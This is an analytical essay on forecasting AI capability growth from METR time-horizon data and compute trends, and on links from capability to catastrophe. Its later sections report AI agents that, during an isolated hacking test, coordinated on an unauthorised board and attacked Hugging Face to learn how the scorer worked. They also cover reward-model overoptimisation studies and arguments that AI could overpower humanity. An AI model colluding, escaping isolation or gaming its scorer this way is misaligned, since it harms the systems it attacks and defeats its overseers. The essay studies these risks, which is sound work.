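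Nobody can reliably forecast when a given ability will first appear. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the reason, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute. Abilities can also appear in smaller models than expected. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although two larger models, LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion, did not.

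Evaluators are more likely to predict a dangerous ability if they measure partial progress toward it, such as how many steps of an attack a model completes. Repeated failures don't rule the ability out. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, and an attacker who can try thousands of times may not need a higher rate.

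## How far the compute and task-length trends can be extended

Forecasters who want to predict which whole tasks AI can do, rather than its scores on particular tests, usually start from METR's time horizon. These forecasts can go wrong if METR has measured the latest models inaccurately, if the trend line bends, if growth in compute slows, or if the test tasks differ from the work people care about.

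### From timed tasks to a trend line

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 contains 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long a task takes a skilled person by hiring professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience. It gives them the same instructions as the AI system and pays extra for speed or success. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours, whereas an ordinary average would give five. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length.

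An AI system then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β. Solving for the length at which p is 80% gives

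80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

With a 50% horizon of h = 12 hours and a slope of β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. With a steeper slope of β = 1 and the same 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
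| 15 minutes | 91% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 92% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 75% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 23% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% | 7% |

The bottom two rows extend the curve past the data, because the January suite has no task longer than 30 hours. Both horizons come from one curve with two adjustable numbers, so the 80% figure is not separate evidence. One of the main researchers behind METR's method points out that a system can get better at very long tasks and still end up with a lower 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes flatter.

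A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length may solve some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling has the same height, and draws a straight line through them. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

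### A doubling time that depends on the starting date

When METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, its estimate of the recent pace changed as well.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the earliest models, so the top row uses those models' old results in both columns. The horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and by a factor of about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

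Part of the faster pace comes from the change of tasks. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But the pace since 2024 was well above the long-run average on the old suite too, so the new tasks did not create the speed-up.

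Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. In the spring of 2026, METR measured a horizon of about 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes log₂(167/16), or 3.4, doublings, which is about 10 months at 89 days each and about 22 months at 196 days each. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which is about 20 months at the fast rate and 45 at the slow one. The gap between the two forecasts therefore grows from about one year to about two.

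METR's original paper, from March 2025, extended the long-run trend and projected that AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month in about 2030. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. A working month is about two doublings from 40 hours. Counting from Astra's release in September, models would reach it in spring 2027 at the new rate and in autumn 2027 at the long-run rate. These dates are now only six months apart, but both are at least two years earlier than METR's first projection.

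People who relied on the long-run trend have repeatedly had to revise their forecasts. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January, when the trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. By early March, with Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, she already thought her forecast much too low. With weeks of the year left, a horizon of a working week has been measured, which is near the top of her range.

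A related forecast was less accurate. Researchers measured the time horizon of models answering without writing out any reasoning, and used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly the whole suite, but even the bottom of the paper's wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

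### How well METR knows the latest points

METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model fails to put an upper bound on its ability, and this model solved some of the hardest ones. METR is also least certain about how long the long tasks take people. It had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take a person eight hours or more.

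In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. A penalty term had made every curve slightly too flat, which inflated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to about 20%. A METR analyst then tried other reasonable choices and got these results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Choice | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as solved | 9 hours |
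| Adjust for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Leave out tasks whose descriptions or solutions are public | 7.2 hours |
| Leave out public tasks and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, a better record counterintuitively produces a lower 50% horizon. When a model fails a few very easy tasks, the fitted curve flattens to allow for them and crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve falls more steeply, which lowers the 50% horizon but nearly doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

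The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from five machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the analyst found no sign that the model had memorised them, so the drop mostly shows how much the result can depend on a few tasks.

The analyst estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of about four. The tasks listed as longest are more likely to have been overestimated, which pushes up the horizons of the best models. To gauge the effect, the analyst added random error to the lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This extrapolation is shaky, because adding about as much error as the data already contain left the horizon unchanged in some simulations and raised it by 150% in others.

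These corrections matter less for a forecast than they seem to. A correction from 12 hours to 5.3 removes 1.2 doublings, which would delay reaching a working month by three or four months at the fast rate and seven or eight at the slow one. If every model's figure were off by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change.

Errors that affect only the longest tasks are more serious because they change the slope of the trend. Tom Cunningham of METR has raised the possibility that such errors contributed to the measured acceleration of 2025. At a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks were twice their true lengths, one of those doublings would be an artefact, and the real doubling time would be about 101 days, still much shorter than 196 days.

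### Four curves through the same points

Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to decide which curve to extend. A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data in early 2026 gave each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and tried four curves for ability over time: a straight line, two that bent upwards, and one that levelled off. A straight line in ability corresponds to a horizon that doubles at regular intervals. With the upward curves, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

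All four curves fit the data about equally well, each with an average squared error of 0.067 in predicting success on a scale from 0 to 1, but their forecasts were very different. The levelling-off curve almost never reached tasks worth a month of human work. The upward curves, given equal weight, reached tasks worth 125 years of human work in 2030 or 2031, depending on how one defines 80% success. The straight line took about 1.7 years longer.

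A small calculation illustrates why past data can't show how far the trend will continue. Suppose the task horizon is now 16 hours, and compare steady doubling with two S-shaped curves that start at the same growth rate but level off at 1,000 hours and 100 hours.

| Time, in units of the initial doubling time | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.3 hours |
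| 0 (now) | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 1 | 32 hours | 31 hours | 28 hours |
| 2 | 64 hours | 61 hours | 43 hours |
| 4 | 256 hours | 206 hours | 75 hours |
| 7 | 2,048 hours | 675 hours | 96 hours |

Three doublings ago the curves differed by at most 16%, well within METR's error bars, which are at least a factor of two in each direction. Four doublings from now the highest curve is more than three times the lowest.

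METR prefers the steady doubling, which its researchers found fitted the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than two alternatives, one in which the horizon grows by a fixed number of minutes a year and one in which it becomes infinite on a fixed date. They have seen no slowdown, and they argue that estimating the ceiling of an S-shaped curve from its early part gives wildly different answers when the data change slightly. When a METR researcher objected that the reanalysis had left out the models before 2023, its author added them. The four fits were then even closer together, though a single smooth curve did not fit well around a visible kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024.

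METR's argument is a good reason not to predict a particular ceiling, but it doesn't rule one out. The same applies to curves that bend upwards. The METR researcher who listed the method's limitations notes that in the AI Futures model, changing the assumption about how sharply the curve bends can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

When a trend is extended by one or two doublings, the choice of curve affects the forecast about as much as measurement error does. Beyond about four doublings, the forecast depends mainly on the choice of curve, and the forecaster needs reasons other than the plotted data for choosing it.

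### What a compute slowdown would do

One such reason could be the growth of compute, which METR's line leaves out because it plots the horizon only against the date. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker add compute in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies spend compute on research. Since compute and horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that growth in the horizon must be proportional to growth in compute.

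A simplified version of the argument starts from

H = (A × C)^θ

where H is the horizon, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, C is training compute and θ is a constant. Writing g for the yearly growth rate of each quantity's logarithm gives

g_H = θ × (g_A + g_C)

If research compute grows as fast as training compute, and steady growth in research produces steady progress in algorithms, then g_A = r × g_C for some constant r. Substituting gives

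g_H = θ × (1 + r) × g_C

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon, after a delay while algorithmic progress slows. A forecaster who treated algorithmic progress as independent of compute would expect a smaller effect, with horizon growth falling by a quarter if algorithms and compute had contributed equally.

Training compute has grown fourfold a year. If that growth corresponds to task length doubling every 196 days, and the two growth rates stay proportional, task length would take the following times to grow from 16 hours to a working month.

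| Growth in compute per year | Doubling time of the horizon | Time to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 196 days | 22 months |
| 3 times | 247 days | 28 months |
| 2 times | 392 days | 44 months |
| 1.35 times | About 900 days | More than 8 years |

The last row shows the case where budgets and training times stay flat and developers gain only from cheaper chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used OpenAI's projection of its future compute, in which growth slows. In one case, they found that AI would reach an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a working month seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

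The model assumes there is no software feedback of the kind that Davidson and the AI Futures Project include, so the seven-year delay depends on that assumption. The proportionality also rests on a single period in which compute and task length both grew steadily, so it can't be tested against past data.

Since 2024 the horizon has doubled about twice as fast as before, and the model can explain this only if the relevant compute also grew about twice as fast. Reinforcement learning may be the reason, since developers started spending on it from a very low base. If, for example, it took 1% of a developer's compute and grew 40-fold a year while the total grew fourfold, it would use all the compute after two years and could then grow only as fast as the total. Some forecasters expected the horizon to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. The doubling time in METR's November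 update is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is a little longer than 89 days, but the tasks have changed again and the difference is well within the error.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, credits much of the recent progress to tools around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checking. If he is right, more compute alone would not continue the trend.

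Physical limits seem unlikely to constrain the growth of training compute for a few years. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used, and roughly what training runs would reach by then if compute kept growing fourfold a year. Electricity and the production of advanced chips were the tightest constraints. The estimate is for what developers could build if they chose to pay for it.

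Paying for this growth is the harder part. If compute grows fourfold a year and chips provide 1.35 times as much compute per dollar each year, the cost of the largest run roughly triples annually. From $500 million, it would rise to nearly $40 billion after four years and about $3 trillion after eight. Developers can slow this rise with longer runs or better chips, but they can't avoid it for long. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, which suggests that a fall in spending would quickly slow progress.

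Companies also use their chips for more than training. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, up 62% from September. If that monthly growth rate lasted another year, each researcher would be using nearly $800,000 worth a day. The growth will stop before then, but while it continues, these agents compete with training runs and experiments for the same chips.

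Extending the compute trend to about 2030 seems reasonable, as long as investors keep paying. Extending it to the mid-2030s would require a different economy, perhaps one that AI had already transformed.

### Whether hours of human work measure difficulty

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubt that the horizon is worth extending at all. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), they praised the care METR had taken over its tasks but argued that the whole graph rests on a flawed premise, that a task's difficulty can be measured by the time a human expert needs.

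The Bayesian reanalysis gives this objection some support. It found that, among tasks that take people equally long, a task one standard deviation harder for AI than average was as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer. On a set of paid freelance software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between models' success and a job's price, which should be a fair proxy for the hours it takes. But an imprecise scale can still show a large enough trend. Horizons grew by a factor of about 70,000 between GPT-2's two seconds or so in 2019 and GPT-6 Astra's working week, and an error of a factor of five or even twenty would not hide that growth.

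In his later essay, Marcus argues that a system that fails half the time can't replace a programmer, and he wants to see results at 95% or 99% success. With h = 12 hours, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds if β is 0.6 and about 7 minutes if β is 1. These figures are extrapolations into the tails of the curve, the part METR knows least about. METR's researcher estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty, while the whole suite has 228 tasks. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is plausible, though both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

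He also stresses that the graph covers only software work, and METR agrees. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found similar exponential growth from very different starting points. Horizons on tasks that require seeing and using a computer screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio still held, a system with a 16-hour horizon in software would manage 10 to 24 minutes of screen work. The recent speed-up may be narrower still. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a program can check the answers.

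Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further, arguing that METR's benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers or endanger anyone. He objects that the tasks are artificial, that they involve no other people or AI systems, that mistakes in them rarely have consequences, and that the human times came from a small and biased group of people. METR had already listed most of the differences between its tasks and real ones in its own paper. METR also accepts that the best engineers would be faster than the people it hired, and that other reasonable ways of handling their times could change the horizons by more than 25%.

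The complaint about the human sample casts more doubt on the length of the time horizons than on their growth rate. If METR's contractors took twice as long as a typical professional, every horizon would be double its correct length, but the doubling time would be unchanged. The complaint about artificial tasks is harder to answer, because the gap between performance on tests and on real work could widen as developers train on tasks that resemble the tests.

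The November update included some tasks of the kind these critics wanted. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments, less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. With results from only one date, nobody yet knows how quickly judgment is improving.

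### What AI companies record about real work

Ramez Naam's critique, published the day of METR's update, compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He estimates that agents can handle research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. He then estimates the 80% horizons that METR's trend implies for the same models, using a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling. Those horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, or six to nine hours.

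OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The calculation below places each rate at the midpoint of its task-length band (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale) and draws METR's curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
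| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes matches Naam's, but partly by luck. He adjusted OpenAI's data upwards to allow for vague instructions, impossible tasks and faulty tools, and this calculation does not. At 50% success, 2.2 hours is about one-eighteenth of METR's figure of a working week. Naam is right that the benchmark greatly overstates the length of the real research tasks that agents can finish alone.

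Some of the gap arises because the two estimates measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may be up to ten times faster, so one hour for OpenAI's researchers can equal several METR hours. Naam acknowledges this and points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. Before his critique, METR had also found that AI performs much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

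Naam also claims that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend. Whether this holds depends on the success rate used. The implied 80% horizon barely moved between March and October, which supports him. But the implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run rate and somewhat slower than its recent one.

The 80% horizon is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the implied 80% horizon would be 26 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would rise only from 2.2 hours to about 2.5. Failures unrelated to length make the 80% horizon even less reliable. If 10% of tasks fail because the request was unclear, agents must succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which halves the 80% horizon when β is 1. Naam's estimate is better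 than this one because he used more of OpenAI's data than these two bands and tried to correct for such failures, but it is also sensitive to small changes.

Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, relays OpenAI's warning that these choices may have changed as the models improved. The figures understate progress if researchers began to hand over harder work, and overstate it if they learned what agents are good at. Google has published data for only one period, so growth can't be measured from it.

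A forecaster could extend OpenAI's series instead of METR's. A working month is 6.2 doublings from 2.2 hours, and at five months per doubling the series would reach it in spring 2029, about two years after the date METR's latest figures give. That forecast would at least concern the kind of work that matters for accelerating AI research. But it reaches 31 months ahead on seven months of data, and by Farmer and Lafond's formula the error in the slope would be by far the largest source of uncertainty.

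## What connects growing capability to catastrophe

Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 Ajeya Cotra of METR said some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". If a feedback loop does improve AI that quickly, she expects the resulting systems to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The first claim extends a measured trend, but the second depends on how AI capabilities relate to harm, which none of the fitted curves measure.

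Researchers have looked for a link between growing capability and catastrophe by measuring how misbehaviour changes with scale and by building risk models like those used for nuclear plants. Others argue for such a link based on how developers train AI.

### Measured trends in misbehaviour

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model scores the language model's answers, and training raises the scores. But the scores only approximate what people want, so a language model can get high scores with answers that people would dislike.

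In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising against a reward model goes wrong. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised language models against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one, treating its score as the true quality.

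They tracked how far optimisation had moved a language model from its starting behaviour with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K. It is zero if every answer is as probable as before, and it grows as the probabilities change. With d = √K, the gain in true quality followed

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants. Best-of-n means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score from the small reward model, and for this method K is about ln n − 1 when n is large. In both formulas true quality rises and then falls, while the small reward model's score keeps rising. The figures below use the first formula with made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

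| Answers to choose from | K | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 0 |

Gao and his co-authors chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which raises K from about 6 to about 10. It predicted the results well. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the peak for sizes in between.

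They could also explain part of the pattern. If the small reward model's only fault were random noise, the true gain would be a fixed share of the apparent gain, for example half if the noise varied as much as the true quality, so true quality would never fall. They attribute the fall mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps favouring length after it has stopped helping.

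*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study, found similar curves for methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves, but a formula with the shape of the best-of-n one did about as well. If the two formulas' curves peak at the same point, the whole gain disappears at 4 times the K of the peak under the best-of-n formula and at 7.4 times under the reinforcement-learning formula.

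The 2022 experiments did not produce a clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model of choosing among random answers. Suppose the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m random answers is then about σ√(2 ln m) better than average. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so it cannot lead a developer to anything better than the best of those. Moving a model by K also limits the gain, to σ√(2K). The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional to

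√(min(ln M, K))

They tested the rule on up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. By this rule, a hundredfold increase in data, say from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the achievable gain by only about a quarter. A developer should let K grow only as fast as ln M, because beyond that point the model risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

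This is closer to a process model than most scaling laws, but it describes how much better answers can become, and its normal distribution gives almost no probability to a rare, disastrous answer. R is measured in units of the spread in quality among ordinary answers, as judged by another network, and nobody has a formula for converting a loss of quality into deaths.

Gao and his co-authors also tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Neither was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They advised caution in extrapolating because their laws might break down for models that could, which are the kind catastrophe scenarios usually involve. An IPCC author could have high confidence that optimising hard against a fixed, imperfect reward model eventually makes answers worse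 in systems like those tested, but should give no confidence level for systems that can deceive their evaluators.

### Whether failures become more systematic

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked a question closer to the catastrophe scenarios: whether more capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They had models answer the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

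error = bias² + variance

A model that always gives the same wrong answer has high bias, and one whose wrong answers are scattered has high variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error due to variance.

On science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, errors became more incoherent the longer models reasoned or the more actions they took. This held even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The effect of model size was less consistent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models became more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and his co-authors expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

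A growing share of random errors would be only partly reassuring. If a model's error falls from 20 to 5 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, its systematic error falls from 10 to 1, but this calculation counts harmless and dangerous mistakes equally. The measure also needs a known correct outcome. An agent that pursued one hidden goal by many different routes could look incoherent because its outcomes varied. The claim that larger models fail less systematically deserves low confidence, because the results depend on the experiment and come from models from 2025 or earlier.

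### What the incidents of 2026 add

The behaviour in the Hugging Face attack is hard to describe as erratic. METR's investigators reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking skills, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scorer worked. Mother Jones describes this as a tendency to put good scores ahead of what the designers wanted. The same thing happens on the falling part of the curves that Gao and his co-authors measured.

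The attack is direct evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission and break into a real company's systems. IPCC authors could report this as fact, with no confidence rating. The attack also weakens the argument that such behaviour occurs only in contrived stories.

A count of incidents does not give a rate. If companies reported one serious incident last year and four this year, but ran ten times as many agents this year, the risk per run fell by 60%. Even with the same number of runs, a rise at least this steep would happen about one time in five if the risk had not changed. Outsiders don't know how many runs ended without trouble or how many break-ins went unnoticed, and the count rises whenever companies look harder or disclose more.

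AI incidents also have no common scale of severity comparable to an earthquake's magnitude. A forecaster might measure the number of agents involved, the number of records stolen or the cost of repairs, and each would produce a different curve.

### Modelling the losses from AI-enabled cybercrime

Insurers and safety engineers estimate rare accidents by breaking them into steps and estimating each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to AI for the non-profit SaferAI. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to ransomware against small firms, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states. For each kind,

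yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues break an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. They calculate the attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each step, given that the previous one succeeded.

They first estimated each factor assuming that AI gives attackers no real help. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve particular tasks in Cybench, a test that uses hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a test that uses real software flaws. Finally, they drew thousands of random combinations of values from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible losses.

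| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI's score on the two tests | Measured: at the time, the best systems solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench |
| Number of attackers, attempts and damage without AI | Partly measured, from incident reports and case studies that cover few failed attacks |
| Chance of completing each step without AI | Mostly judgment, because few data exist |
| Effect of a given test score on each factor | Judgment only |

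The last row gives the relation between capability and harm. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached supplied it for one scenario, ransomware against small firms. Each had to make 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other eight scenarios, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

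With the best AI of late 2025, seven of the nine scenarios showed higher losses than without AI. The largest increase was in amateur phishing, although neither test measures the ability to deceive people. Losses were lower for large-company ransomware and state espionage. Murray and colleagues think this is because the simulated experts expected clumsy tools to slow skilled attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which reduced the average.

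For ransomware against small firms, where the team could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probability estimates were on average within 6% of the humans'. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. After multiplication, the increase in total loss that the human experts estimated was in some cases more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. Such gaps grow quickly when the factors are multiplied. If AI raised each of the four factors by 50%, losses would rise about fivefold, but if it raised each by 10%, they would rise by less than half.

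Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but publishing them lets critics dispute a specific step. In principle, researchers could replace some of the judgments with measurements by comparing attackers with and without AI. These trials are expensive, cover only existing systems and are impossible for state espionage. For now, an IPCC author could probably report, with low confidence, the direction of the change for common crimes such as phishing, but not its size.

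The method works less well for catastrophe. It estimates expected losses in dollars, and its designers say they did not separately model the rare, extreme attacks that may account for much of the harm. They also leave out improvements in defence. If a kind of attack has never happened, the baseline number of attackers and attempts is zero, so multiplying it always gives a risk of zero. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) makes the same point about loss of control, which has no precedent, and concludes that early models must rely heavily on experts. American nuclear regulators sometimes do the same, but nuclear engineers also have long records of how often pumps and valves fail.

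### A threshold in the equations

A forecaster with no baseline could try to derive the chance of disaster from a general theory of sudden change. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) pictures an AI system as a ball resting in a valley. When a quantity α rises past a critical value, the valley disappears and the ball rolls far away. Losses are zero below the critical value and can be very large above it. Perrier concludes that the chance of an extreme loss is essentially the chance that α crosses the critical value, and that losses follow a power law, in which extreme events are far more common than under a normal distribution.

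The mathematics does not establish this. The working example is a landscape of height x³ − αx, where x is the ball's position. Its flat points are where 3x² = α, so there is no valley while α is negative. When α turns positive, a valley appears at zero and gradually moves away. This is the opposite of a safe resting place vanishing. The proof also assumes that larger losses require ever smaller steps past the threshold, but in the example losses grow with distance past it, so a larger loss requires a larger step. The chance of a catastrophe then depends on how far α can go. If the probability of a step falls exponentially with its size and losses are proportional to the step, the probability of a loss also falls exponentially with its size. The power law appears only if α itself already has extreme values.

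The one result that still holds is that the chance of a large loss cannot exceed the chance of crossing the threshold. This could be useful to a regulator who knew what α was. Perrier suggests that α could be computing power, the system's degree of independence or the strength of attacks on it, but has no data on any of them. If α were training compute, and that grew fourfold a year, a threshold at ten times today's level would be 20 months away, and one at ten thousand times today's level would be more than six years away. No one has evidence that the threshold is at either level. Because nobody has identified the quantities in this relation, the IPCC scale has no rating for it.

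### Predicting the end without the path

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think that fitted curves and risk models are unnecessary. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that nobody can foresee the details but the outcome is clear. Yudkowsky's confidence also predates the recent trends. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky wrote in April 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem of aligning AI.

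Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can reward an AI's behaviour in training but do not choose the motives that produce it. Natural selection favoured people who ate energy-rich food and produced a species that enjoys ice cream, which would have been hard to predict beforehand. In the same way, they write, a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". They argue that few of the possible preferences, pursued by something far more capable than people, leave room for human survival, so people die as a side effect. Engineers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on one that is strong enough.

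A prediction like this can work without tracking every detail. We know that a 10-gram ice cube in 200 grams of water at 80°C will melt, even though nobody can calculate where each molecule will go. Far more arrangements of the molecules correspond to water at a single temperature than to ice beside hot water, so the random motion of the molecules melts the ice and evens out the temperature.

But physicists can also calculate how much ice will melt and how far the water will cool. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, and each gram of water gives up 4.18 joules for every degree it cools, so the water in the glass ends at about 72°C. If the ice were a one-kilogram block, the same water would melt only about 200 grams of it. The theory therefore predicts when the ice won't all melt, and people have checked its numbers in many experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable calculation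 of which training methods or levels of capability would leave people alive.

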